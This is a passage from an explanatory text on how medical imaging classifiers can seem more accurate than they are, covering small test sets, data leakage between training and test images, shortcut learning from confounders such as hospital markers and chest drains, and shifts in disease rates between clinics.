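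Flint and colleagues ran two further experiments to separate the effects of training set size and test set size. SVMs trained on 20 people and tested on 300 had accuracies from 32% to 69%, so small training sets produced some poor classifiers but no highly accurate ones. They then trained a single SVM on 1,254 people and tested it on random groups of different sizes. The same classifier's measured accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% in groups of 20, and from 51% to 79% in groups of 100. They concluded that a large dataset protects against inflated results only if the test set is large.

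The same pattern appeared in 48 other set-ups, including SVMs with curved boundaries, and even with a program that guessed, so it depends on the number of test cases rather than on depression or SVMs. The finding that training size hardly mattered may be more specific to this task. The linear SVM stopped improving at about 30 training cases, and a CNN would normally need many more.

Chance makes results too low as often as too high, so it cannot by itself explain why published accuracies tend to be too high. Flint and colleagues point to publication bias, because journals are less likely to publish low results. If 20 teams each tested a classifier with a true accuracy of 61% on 20 patients, the chance that at least one team would measure 80% or more would be about 72%.

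### How test information reaches training

A larger test set does not help if the classifier has already used information from it. Wen and colleagues, whose comparison of CNNs with an SVM for Alzheimer's disease appeared earlier, also reviewed 32 papers that applied CNNs to the same problem. They found four kinds of leakage:

- A wrong split puts images of one patient in both the training and the test set. This can happen when a team cuts each brain scan into slices and divides the slices at random, or when patients have had several scans.
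- In a late split, the team selects features or makes altered copies of images before it sets the test data aside. Two rotated copies of one scan can then end up on opposite sides.
- Biased transfer learning starts from a network that has already trained on some of the test patients for a different task.
- Without an independent test set, the team chooses its settings by their accuracy on the test images and then reports that accuracy as the result.

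Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that more than half of the papers may have suffered from leakage, but in their discussion they count 16 of 32, which is exactly half. Leakage was clear in six of these, and the other ten were described too vaguely to rule it out. All had passed peer review. One of the doubtful papers reported 99% accuracy, but two other groups that ran its published code got 82%.

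Wen and colleagues' CNNs reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76% to 89% on test data free of leakage. Their linear SVM, trained on voxels, reached 88%, so it is doubtful that the CNNs reported as near-perfect in that period had found signs of disease that SVMs missed.

SVMs are especially prone to leakage from splitting the data too late, because the radiomics studies that use them usually keep only a few of many measurements. Suppose a team has 1,000 measurements that are pure noise. About 50 will pass the usual significance test (p < 0.05) by chance. If the team selects those 50 using all its patients and cross-validates afterwards, the measurements will seem to work on the test patients too, because their data helped determine the selection. Repeating the selection within each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training patients,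 prevents this.

Pozzi and colleagues cite an analysis of ten public radiomics datasets in which this error raised the AUC by up to 0.15. Oversampling before splitting the data can inflate the AUC more. Oversampling adds artificial patients to the rarer class, often by blending the measurements of real ones, so a training case may be partly made from a test patient. In one study, oversampling too early raised the AUC by up to 0.34 and produced values as high as 0.90 on random data. Five of 34 radiomics papers from 2023 probably contained this oversampling error. Teams can also leak information by using all patients together to correct for scanner differences or to calculate the averages used to rescale measurements.

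### Slices from one patient in both sets

Splitting data incorrectly can produce a nearly perfect validation score. Wen and colleagues showed this with a CNN that classified single brain slices. When they split the data by slice, its balanced accuracy was 100% in validation but 75% on a test set without leakage. The two figures were close, at 79% and 76%, when they split by patient.

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much leakage inflates accuracy for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. They trained three CNNs on several datasets, splitting each dataset once by patient and once by slice. Accuracy was 25 to 55 percentage points higher with the slice split. For Parkinson's disease, it rose from around 50%, no better than guessing, to between 93% and 98%. They also assigned the labels "Alzheimer's" and "healthy" to 200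 people at random. Accuracy was about 50% with the patient split and about 95% with the slice split, even though there was no disease pattern to learn.

When slices from one brain appear in both the training and test sets, a network can recognise the person and repeat the label from training, because neighbouring slices are so alike. Exact copies of training images are even easier to classify. An SVM whose kernel is too narrow to be useful on new patients would still label every copy correctly, so it could appear highly accurate on a test set full of copies.

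Heart scans offer more direct evidence that networks can identify individual patients. *More slices, less truth* (Glavaški and Velicki, 2022) used MRI scans of 45 patients in four groups, three with heart disease and one healthy. The error rate was 2% when the test images came from patients in the training set and 47% when they came from new patients. The same kind of network also identified which of the 45 patients an image came from, with an error rate of 1.5%. The 47% figure is imprecise because it is based on one test patient per group, but sampling error is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

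Yagis and colleagues may have measured an unusually large effect, because their networks overfitted heavily and did poorly on new patients. Better training would have narrowed the gap between the two splits. They also found that small datasets made the problem worse. With 34 people instead of 200, accuracy for Alzheimer's disease fell to 54–57% with the patient split but stayed at about 99% with the slice split.

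Data leakage also affects microscopy and eye imaging. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites a microscopy study in which accuracy rose by up to 41 points when small tiles from the same patient's tissue were in both the training and test sets. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) points out that a random split can put a patient's left eye in the training set and the right eye in the test set.

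Leakage can be hard for outside researchers to prove. A 2021 paper reported accuracies close to 100% for a ResNet-18, a CNN with 18 layers, that distinguished stages of cognitive decline on scans of brain activity. Nicholas, To and colleagues (2022), in *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease*, tried to replicate the result. Across seven comparisons, their median accuracy was 46% when they split the data by patient and 84% when they split it by slice. Their test sets had only 16 people each, too few for a precise estimate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop from near 100% to 46%. The original paper reported splitting the data by patient. Nicholas and colleagues could not get its code and used a newer release of the data, so the cause of the discrepancy remains unknown.

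### Copies in a popular brain tumour dataset

Leakage is still common in 2026, and teams can download public datasets that already contain it. Many papers on brain tumours use a dataset from the data-sharing website Kaggle that combines three older collections and is already divided into training and test images. Its curator released a second version in February 2026 and described it as having no duplicates and no overlap between the two sets.

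In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) audited that version in October. Of its 1,600 test images, 1,269 (79%) had a copy in the training set. Most of these copies were mirrored or rotated, and an earlier search that didn't check for such changes had found only 757 affected test images. The curators had imported many slices from one of the older collections more than once, often with one copy mirrored. That collection came with patient numbers, so Duong and colleagues could trace 917 test images to their patients. Of these, 915 came from patients who also had images in the training set. Only 87 of the 1,600 test images neither had a known copy in the training set nor came from a patient known to be in it.

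To measure the effect, Duong and colleagues retrained the same models on the same images, but kept each known patient's images together, along with all detected copies. Pretrained networks trained further on the tumour images lost 3.3 to 3.6 points, ending at about 94%. Simpler classifiers using fixed features from a pretrained network lost 3.3 to 7.8 points. On images with no detected link to the training data, the further-trained networks showed no clear change, which supports leakage as the cause. The baseline split already kept together the copies found in the earlier search, so the losses do not include any inflation from those copies.

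Li and Oluwadare found a similar effect in the older collection, which contains 3,064 slices from 233 patients and no exact duplicates. Balanced accuracy was 3.2 to 4.6 points lower when they split the data by patient. For one network it fell from 98.2% to 93.9%, so the average error rate more than tripled, from 1.8% to 6.1%.

These losses are much smaller than those for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, probably because the networks could classify most tumours in new patients. A leaked test tends to give an accuracy above 90% whether the task is easy or impossible, so leakage inflates accuracy most for the classifiers that do worst on new patients.

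Deleting duplicate images from a test set does not show how much they inflated accuracy. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, removed 460 copied test images from the same Kaggle collection, and the balanced accuracy of nine networks changed by less than one point on average. But 95.5% of the test images that they could trace shared a patient with the training set, and deleting copies does not separate patients. Vangala and colleagues warn that the stable score does not prove the test was sound. Duong and colleagues first estimated the inflation at less than half a point by comparing copied with uncopied test images. They later called that estimate wrong, because the two groups of images came from different sources and the search had missed most of the copies. Retraining the networks with no patient in both the training and test sets is a better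 way to measure the inflation.

### Signs of these faults in a paper

A clinician can first estimate a cautious 95% margin of error, in percentage points, by dividing 100 by the square root of the number of patients in the test set. The margin is 20 points for 25 patients, 10 for 100 and 5 for 400. For sensitivity, the calculation uses only the number of diseased patients. Counting images instead of patients makes a study look more precise than it is. In the older tumour collection, 3,064 slices would suggest a margin of less than 2 points, while 233 patients give nearly 7.

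The methods section should state that all of a patient's images were kept together in either the training set or the test set. A sentence such as "we randomly divided the slices" is a strong warning, and failing to describe the split is a weaker one. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of dental X-ray studies, found that only 4 of 16 publications confirmed a split by patient, and it advises editors to treat an unstated split as a red flag. Public datasets without patient numbers deserve particular suspicion. Software can find copied images in them, but according to *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, checking for shared patients requires information that identifies the patient or the examination.

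The accuracy is probably too high if the authors selected features, balanced the classes or made altered copies of images before they split the data. It is also probably too high if they compared many models on the test set and reported the best one. A paper that describes only a training and a test set should explain how the authors chose their settings without using the test images.

Very high accuracy is another reason for doubt when larger studies report lower accuracy on the same task. For example, a small study that reports 90% accuracy for depression on MRI has to be weighed against the 60% to 65% that 49 teams achieved on a large test set. This comparison would have given readers reason to question the ResNet-18 paper, even though its description of the split appeared correct. With public code, other researchers could have looked for the cause, and a test on another hospital's patients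 would have shown whether the result held.

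## Classifiers that learn shortcuts instead of disease

A shortcut is a feature that a classifier uses to predict the label even though it is not evidence of the disease, such as one hospital's marker on its films. Most shortcuts come from a confounder, a factor such as age, scanner or hospital that is linked to both the image and the diagnosis. If the shortcut also predicts the label in the test images, the test can give a misleading result, even if it includes thousands of patients who were not in the training set.

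### Why training rewards shortcuts

Because the training loss depends only on outputs and labels, nothing in it separates lung from marker. Suppose that half the training X-rays show pneumonia, and that a metal marker from one hospital appears on 90% of those and on 10% of the others. The network can also detect haze in the lung, on 70% of the pneumonia X-rays and 20% of the others. Each feature has the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. In the last layer of a network that outputs a single probability, the slope of the loss for the weight of feature j is

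(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ

where N is the number of images, pᵢ is the probability of pneumonia that the network gives image i, yᵢ is 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 otherwise, and xᵢⱼ is the value of the feature. If every pᵢ starts at 0.5, the slope is −0.2 for the marker and −0.125 for the haze. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its slope, so the marker's weight at first grows 1.6 times as fast.

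Once the network has learned the marker, it learns the haze more slowly. A network that used only the marker would output 90% for X-rays that have it and 10% for the rest. If marker and haze occur independently within each group, the slope for the haze then shrinks from −0.125 to −0.045. If every pneumonia X-ray had the marker and no others did, the slope would approach zero as the network's outputs approached 100% and 0%, and the network might learn very little about lungs.

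A test set from the same hospitals cannot reveal that a network relies on the marker. After a random split, about 90% of the pneumonia X-rays in the test set also have the marker, so a network that used nothing else would be about 90% accurate. At a hospital that doesn't use the marker, it would classify every X-ray as normal. Keeping all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set prevents leakage, but the marker would still be correlated with pneumonia in both sets.

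### What counts as evidence of a shortcut

A classifier does not necessarily rely on a feature that is correlated with disease in its data. Researchers can check whether a marker is correlated with pneumonia by counting. They can also check whether the hospital can be identified from the images, or from a network's internal values, by training a second classifier to do so. Neither result shows that the pneumonia classifier uses the marker. To test that, researchers have to change the marker and see whether the diagnosis changes, or use images in which the marker is no longer correlated with the disease and see whether accuracy falls. They can also cover parts of the image. *Mask of Truth* uses this method to show that CNNs can rely on irrelevant regions.

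*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 paper on how language shapes people's thinking about AI, describes an experiment in which Hill and colleagues trained a CNN to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans. It did so with moderate accuracy. They also tried to predict beer drinking. A knee shows no direct sign of either habit, so the network probably relied on something correlated with diet, perhaps age, sex or the hospital. The 2026 paper argues that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding. That seems too strong, since a person who could guess a patient's age and home region from an X-ray might also guess their diet better than chance. It would be a serious mistake, though, to conclude from the result that beans affect knees.

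### Hospitals, departments and scanners

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from NIH. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that combined the two. Within that test set, its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

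The mixed AUC is higher because many of the X-rays can be ranked correctly by hospital alone. About 91% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai, and 80% of the others came from NIH. If we pick one pneumonia X-ray and one other at random, ranking them by hospital gives the right order 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half in the AUC. Together these give an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a program that ignored the images.

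Zech and colleagues also showed that a CNN could recognise the hospital an X-ray came from, with 99.95% accuracy for NIH X-rays and 99.98% for those from Mount Sinai. Metal markers that show the patient's left or right side made this easy, but the CNN could also identify the hospital from most regions of an image alone. To find out whether the pneumonia networks used the hospital to predict disease, they built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of these cases between the hospitals varied. They tested each network on new patients from the two hospitals and on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

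| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. This is good evidence that the network relied on the hospital to make its predictions, because the researchers changed only the link between hospital and disease. It is less clear how much the shortcut hurt new patients. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the margins of error around its AUCs of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap. The original network, trained on all the data from both hospitals, had an AUC of 0.815 in Indiana, which was no worse than networks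 trained at Mount Sinai (0.756) or NIH (0.725) alone. The main harm in that case was that the network's AUC of 0.931 overstated the performance any single hospital could expect.

Training and testing at one hospital doesn't rule out the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a CNN could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand. They did not test whether the pneumonia network used the department to make its predictions, so it is unclear whether the department was a shortcut.

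Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, tested whether fracture detection relied on facts about the patient and the care. They classified 23,557 hip X-rays, about 3% of them with a fracture, with an AUC of 0.78. The same image features predicted 19 other facts about the patient and the care, including the scanner model (AUC 1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). They then paired each test X-ray that had a fracture with one from the most similar patient without a fracture. When they matched patients by age and sex, the AUC was still 0.76. It fell to 0.67 when they also matched by body mass index, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52, about the same as guessing, when they added the scanner, department and other details of care.

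*SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, lists "scanner identity predicting hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy" among the documented examples. If this refers to the study by Badgeley and colleagues, it misstates the result. Their perfect AUC was for recognising the scanner from the image, not for predicting the fracture from the scanner.

Their design also made a shortcut more likely. Instead of training the whole CNN on hips, they took a network trained on everyday pictures, reduced its output for each X-ray to ten numbers and fitted a simple linear classifier to those. The scanner model was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the classifier had plenty of information about the scanner and perhaps little about the bone. They had also shrunk the images to 299 by 299 pixels, and only 572 training X-rays had a fracture.

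Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on results from a better-designed Australian network by Gale and colleagues. The network's AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Gale's team had used twice as many training images, four times the proportion of fractures and partly hand-checked labels. One CNN located the hip joint, and a second classified a detailed crop of it, which excluded most of the background. Badgeley's team had fewer details of care to match on, so this test was less strict, but an AUC of 0.99 after matching makes it unlikely that the network relied heavily on the details that were matched.

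Such shortcuts can also lead doctors who know the patient to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a recent fall triples the odds of a fracture, and the network's score already reflects this because patients who fall tend to go to a particular scanner. A doctor who reads the score and then triples the odds has counted the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treats the score and the patient's details as independent evidence. Its AUC was 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both and 0.79 for the patient's details alone. The loss is small, but AUC measures only ranking, and double counting would distort the predicted probabilities more.

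### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In 2020 many teams built COVID-19 classifiers by taking X-rays of patients with the disease from one collection and X-rays of people without it from another, so any difference between the collections could help predict the label. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most of the published papers it discusses took their comparison images from a collection of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were not children. A network could have scored well by distinguishing children from adults.

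In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays to see what it had learned. They trained it on 408 COVID-19 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 older X-rays from NIH. The AUC was 0.992 on held-out images from these collections but 0.76 on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, a loss of about half of the classifier's advantage over guessing. They then trained on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same region. The AUC was 0.995 on held-out Spanish images but 0.70 on the first dataset.

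DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the Spanish patients were simply harder to diagnose, since images chosen for publication may show unusually clear disease. They counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the drop in performance remained. It also remained with a smaller CNN and with a linear classifier on fixed image features, so an overly complex network was not the cause.

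Heatmaps highlighted side markers and image edges, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some of these features by editing the images. They swapped the side markers between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. For the patient without COVID-19, the network's log odds of disease rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to almost 50%. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the output more. For the patient with COVID-19, the probability fell only from 99.99% to 98.7%, so the diagnosis did not change. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the odds of COVID-19, because patients in the positive collection were more often positioned that way.

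The networks had probably learned something about the disease too. When DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the markers and borders but also made the lungs whiter, as COVID-19 does. They could not directly measure how much of the classifier's performance came from signs of disease, but they inferred that it was only a minority. Half of the performance disappeared in the new hospitals, and some of the remaining half may have come from shortcuts that also work there.

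That possibility limits what a test at another hospital can show. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that recognises sex will gain accuracy in both. DeGrave and colleagues found that, at new hospitals, CNNs could still recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back. *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays, gives age as a similar example, because networks can estimate it and an enlarged heart is more common in older people. A good result at another hospital therefore does not prove that the classifier is detecting the disease, although a poor one is a strong warning.

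Cleaning the images helped less than researchers had hoped. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* excluded large age differences and low-resolution images taken from PDFs, and cropped each image to the lungs, but its networks still learned features specific to the source. The paper suggests that sicker patients may have been lying down, or that a dedicated COVID-19 ward may have had its own X-ray machine. Methods that force a network to ignore the source cannot help when each source has only one label, because the network would then have to ignore the disease too. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that better data had made a large difference in their study and new network designs had made little.

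### Ink on the skin and drains in the chest

Some shortcuts are traces of what a doctor has already noticed or done. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before removing it, so ink may be more common in pictures of melanoma. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes a direct test of whether the ink affects a CNN's diagnoses. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, before and after marking the skin next to them. They gave both sets to a CNN trained by its developers on more than 120,000 images and allowed on the European market as a medical device.

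The network's false alarms rose from 17 of the 107 harmless moles without ink to 58 with ink, and its specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. The moles were the same, so the ink must have caused the difference. The AUC fell much less, from 0.969 to 0.922, because the ink raised the scores of both melanomas and harmless moles, which left most of the ranking intact. Reporting only the AUC would have made the problem look minor.

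Cropping the marked pictures to the mole reduced the false alarms to three, fewer than in the original pictures. This suggests that other features of the surrounding skin had also raised the scores, or that the network did better when the mole filled more of the frame. The study's explanation, that ink was common in the melanoma training pictures, is plausible but unconfirmed.

A chest drain is a more dangerous shortcut for detecting pneumothorax because patients who have one are already being treated. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and the drain is a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a CNN trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had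 no drain. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without.

A classifier's average sensitivity can hide poor detection of pneumothorax in patients without a chest drain. Suppose that, of 100 patients with a pneumothorax, 80 have a drain and 20 do not. If the classifier finds 76 of the 80 and 8 of the 20, its overall sensitivity is 84%, but its sensitivity in patients without a drain is only 40%.

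| | Patients | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80 | 76 | 4 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 84 | 16 | 84% |

If an emergency department used this classifier to find new cases, its sensitivity would be about 40%, because the patients would not yet have been treated with drains. A second hospital that tested it on archived X-rays with the same share of drains would again measure a sensitivity of 84%, so an external test could miss the fault.

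The gap in AUC does not prove that the network relied on drains, because untreated pneumothoraces may also be smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence from an experiment on CheXpert, another public collection of chest X-rays. Drains are not equally common in men and women in CheXpert, and networks trained on the natural mix detected pneumothorax significantly better in one sex than in the other. When the researchers balanced the data by the presence of drains, the difference was no longer significant. This result is consistent with the networks using drains to detect pneumothorax, although a real difference between the sexes may remain.

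### Age, head motion and site in brain imaging

SVMs also learn shortcuts, and training them to keep their weights small can make the problem worse. Suppose all the patients with a disease had their brain scans on one machine and all the healthy volunteers had theirs on another. Background brightness differs by exactly 4 units between the groups because of the machines, and a texture measure differs by exactly 1 unit because of the disease. The groups' scores must differ by 2 to place them on opposite edges of the strip. The smallest weights that achieve this are 0.47 for brightness and 0.12 for texture. Brightness then supplies 94% of the difference in scores, although texture alone would have separated the groups perfectly. At a hospital where everyone is scanned on the same machine, most of that difference disappears.

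An SVM can easily pick up differences between scanners because they affect many radiomic features, as they did in the scans of rice and wood. Badgeley et al. and DeGrave et al. also found shortcuts with linear classifiers on fixed features, and such classifiers work much like a linear SVM.

In brain imaging, age and head motion are common confounders. Patients often move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers do, and older people move more than young adults. Motion distorts the images, so a classifier may appear to detect a disease when it is detecting movement. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022) measured how much such confounders contribute to predictions. They used ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Like a linear SVM, it gives each measurement a weight and penalises large weights.

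In one experiment, models predicted fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from scans of brain activity in about 600 adults aged 18 to 88. Their average error was 4.10 points, compared with 6.05 for models trained on shuffled scores. But fluid intelligence falls with age, and a model given only the participants' ages had an error of 4.03. On a test set chosen so that age and intelligence were almost unrelated, the scan-based models had an error of 4.31, barely better than the 4.60 for models trained on shuffled scores, because they had mostly learned to detect age.

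The result for head motion was different in the same participants. Older participants had moved more, and the correlation between motion and age was strong. Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted age from the scans with an average error of 6.17 years. On a test set in which age and motion were almost unrelated, the error was 6.49 years, so the model could predict age almost as accurately without relying on motion.

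### Removing a confounder, and how removal fails

The usual correction estimates how much each measurement depends on the confounder and subtracts that part. If X holds the brain measurements and z the confounder, say age, the correction fits a line to the training data and computes

ŵ = (zᵀz)⁻¹ zᵀX and X_clean = X − zŵ

where ŵ is the estimated change in each measurement per year of age. The program then applies the same ŵ to the test patients. If a brain region loses 20 cubic millimetres a year, a patient ten years older than average gets 200 added back.

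This correction works badly when the confounder is correlated with the disease. Suppose that all the healthy volunteers are 70 and all the patients are 80, and that ageing shrinks the region by 20 cubic millimetres a year and the disease shrinks it by another 100. The groups then differ by 300 cubic millimetres, 200 from ageing and 100 from the disease. The fitted line attributes all of this to age, at 30 a year, so the correction removes the effect of the disease as well as the effect of ageing. Real groups overlap in age, which reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it.

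Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted age from the brain scans of 9,302 adults in the UK Biobank, a large health study. After they subtracted the effect of head motion, the average error rose from 4.82 to 8.23 years. Models trained on shuffled ages had a smaller error, 7.12 years. On test participants whose age and motion were almost unrelated, the error was only 5.08 years, so the scans did contain information about age beyond motion, and the correction had removed it.

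A straight-line correction can also remove too little when a confounder's effect is curved, while a more flexible formula may fit chance patterns and subtract useful signal. Estimating the correction from training and test patients together leaks information from the test set into training. In a simulation by Chyzhyk and colleagues, this joint correction erased a real link between brain and outcome. On the fluid intelligence data it barely changed the error (4.08 instead of 4.10), although the prediction depended heavily on age.

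Correcting for a variable can create a false association between the brain measurement and the diagnosis if both influence that variable. For example, if a hospital admits people who have either of two unrelated diseases, patients without one disease are more likely to have the other. Correcting for hospital admission would have a similar effect and could make one disease appear to protect against the other.

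Another approach leaves the training data unchanged and selects test patients so that the confounder no longer predicts the diagnosis. Chyzhyk and colleagues wrote a program that removes participants a few at a time until confounder and diagnosis are nearly independent in the remaining fifth of the data, which becomes the test set. For a confounder with separate categories, such as hospital site, it may be enough to test on sites that supplied no training data, after balancing the diagnoses if necessary. These tests measure how much a classifier depends on the confounder but don't reduce that dependence. If confounder and diagnosis are too closely linked, the program keeps choosing the same few participants for the test set, and handling several confounders at once requires far more data.

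Whether to remove a confounder depends on how the classifier will be used. Patients with a given disease may move more at every hospital, and a classifier that uses this motion could still detect them, although Chyzhyk and colleagues would want proof that the scan adds information beyond a simple measure of motion. A link between disease and scanner that arose because one site recruited more patients is an accident of the study and should be removed.

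### Newer networks and foundation models

The best-known cases date from 2018 to 2020, but later networks have the same weakness. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) deliberately built shortcuts into breast MRI data. In one training set, all the image slices with a tumour came from scanners of one magnetic field strength (1.5 or 3 tesla) and all the slices without a tumour came from scanners of the other. The validation set had the same pattern, but the test set held 150 randomly chosen patients. ResNet-50, a CNN, was 99% accurate on the validation set and 52% on the test set. A vision transformer fell from 99% to 55%. When the training patients were chosen randomly, the same CNN reached at least 77% on the test set. People cannot tell the two field strengths apart by looking at the images, so a radiologist checking the training set would not have seen the shortcut.

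Other features did less harm, even though Won and colleagues linked them to the label in the same way. When all the slices with a tumour came from white patients and all the others from Asian patients, the CNN was 85% accurate in validation and 72% in the test. When the researchers divided the slices by the type of surgery the patient was going to have, test accuracy was 74%. A perfect correlation therefore misled the networks completely only if the feature was also easier to read from the image than the tumour was. Perfect correlations are rare in hospital data, so the experiment shows which features can become shortcuts but gives little evidence of how often they do.

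*SHORTKIT-ML* warns that shortcuts in a pretrained foundation model can pass to every classifier built on it. Tests with the benchmark PathoROB give some reason for concern, because several pathology models grouped microscope images by medical centre more strongly than by biology. Such a model may place a tumour slide closer to a slide of healthy tissue from the same centre than to a tumour slide from another centre. Differences in staining and scanning could produce this pattern.

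Strong grouping by centre shows that the model encodes where a slide came from in an easily usable form, but a tumour classifier built on the model might still ignore this information. The classifier is most likely to rely on it when one centre supplies most of the tumours and another most of the healthy tissue, as with the two hospitals in the pneumonia study. To check, a team can train one classifier on such data and another on data in which both centres supply equal shares of the tumours and of the healthy tissue, then compare the two classifiers on slides from a third centre.

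## Failures when scanners, patients or disease rates change

A classifier that has learned real signs of disease can still fail on images or patients unlike those in its training data. Researchers call this difference dataset shift. It may exist when a hospital first installs the classifier, or begin years later with a replacement scanner or an update to the scanner's software.

### Four probabilities that can change

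If x is an image and y is the diagnosis, there are two ways to write the probability of meeting them together:

p(x, y) = p(x | y) p(y) = p(y | x) p(x)

The bar means "given", so p(x | y) is the probability of an image given the diagnosis. A shift can change any of the four terms on the right.

The distribution of images, p(x), changes when a scanner produces sharper pictures or a hospital begins to see younger patients. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys that performed much worse on new patients. The new patients were 35 weeks old on average, down from 61, and their images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the affected kidney helped only slightly, which suggests that the appearance of the images mattered more.

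The disease rate, p(y), can differ widely between hospitals. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 46% of the test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 26% at Emory University and all but two of the 449 cases in a third dataset.

The appearance of the disease, p(x | y), changes when patients are more or less ill than those in the training data. In *Pre-trained MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification models to classify memory clinic patients*, de Vos, Schouten and colleagues (2020) trained their models on people with Alzheimer's disease who averaged 20.4 out of 30 on a short test of memory and thinking. The Alzheimer's patients in the memory clinics averaged 24.0, so their disease was milder and probably harder to see on a scan.

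Finally, p(y | x) changes when people label the same image differently. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) counted a mammogram as a cancer case if a cancer appeared within a set time, and varied that time. Extending it from one year to three lowered the radiologists' sensitivity from 93% to 54%, although the images and readings were the same.

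These shifts often occur together. A new scanner changes the images of both healthy and diseased patients, so it affects both p(x) and p(x | y). The equation also shows that a change in the disease rate alone usually changes p(y | x), even though everyone labels images as before.

### Disease rates and false alarms

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients.

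| Disease rate | Diseased patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% |

The classifier makes the same proportion of errors in each group at both clinics. At the second clinic, however, there are so many more healthy patients than diseased ones that false alarms swamp the true ones. The share of alarms that are true, called the positive predictive value, is

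PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

where π is the disease rate. In a test set with equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, it would be 90%. A paper that reports only sensitivity, specificity and AUC gives no warning of this, because none of the three depends directly on the disease rate.

The percentages that a classifier attaches to its diagnoses also become wrong. If the new disease rate is known, a simple formula corrects them:

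new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

Here π₁ is the disease rate for which the probabilities were accurate and π₂ is the new one. A patient with a 50% probability of disease at the first clinic has odds of 1. Moving to the second clinic divides the odds by 11, which gives a probability of 8%.

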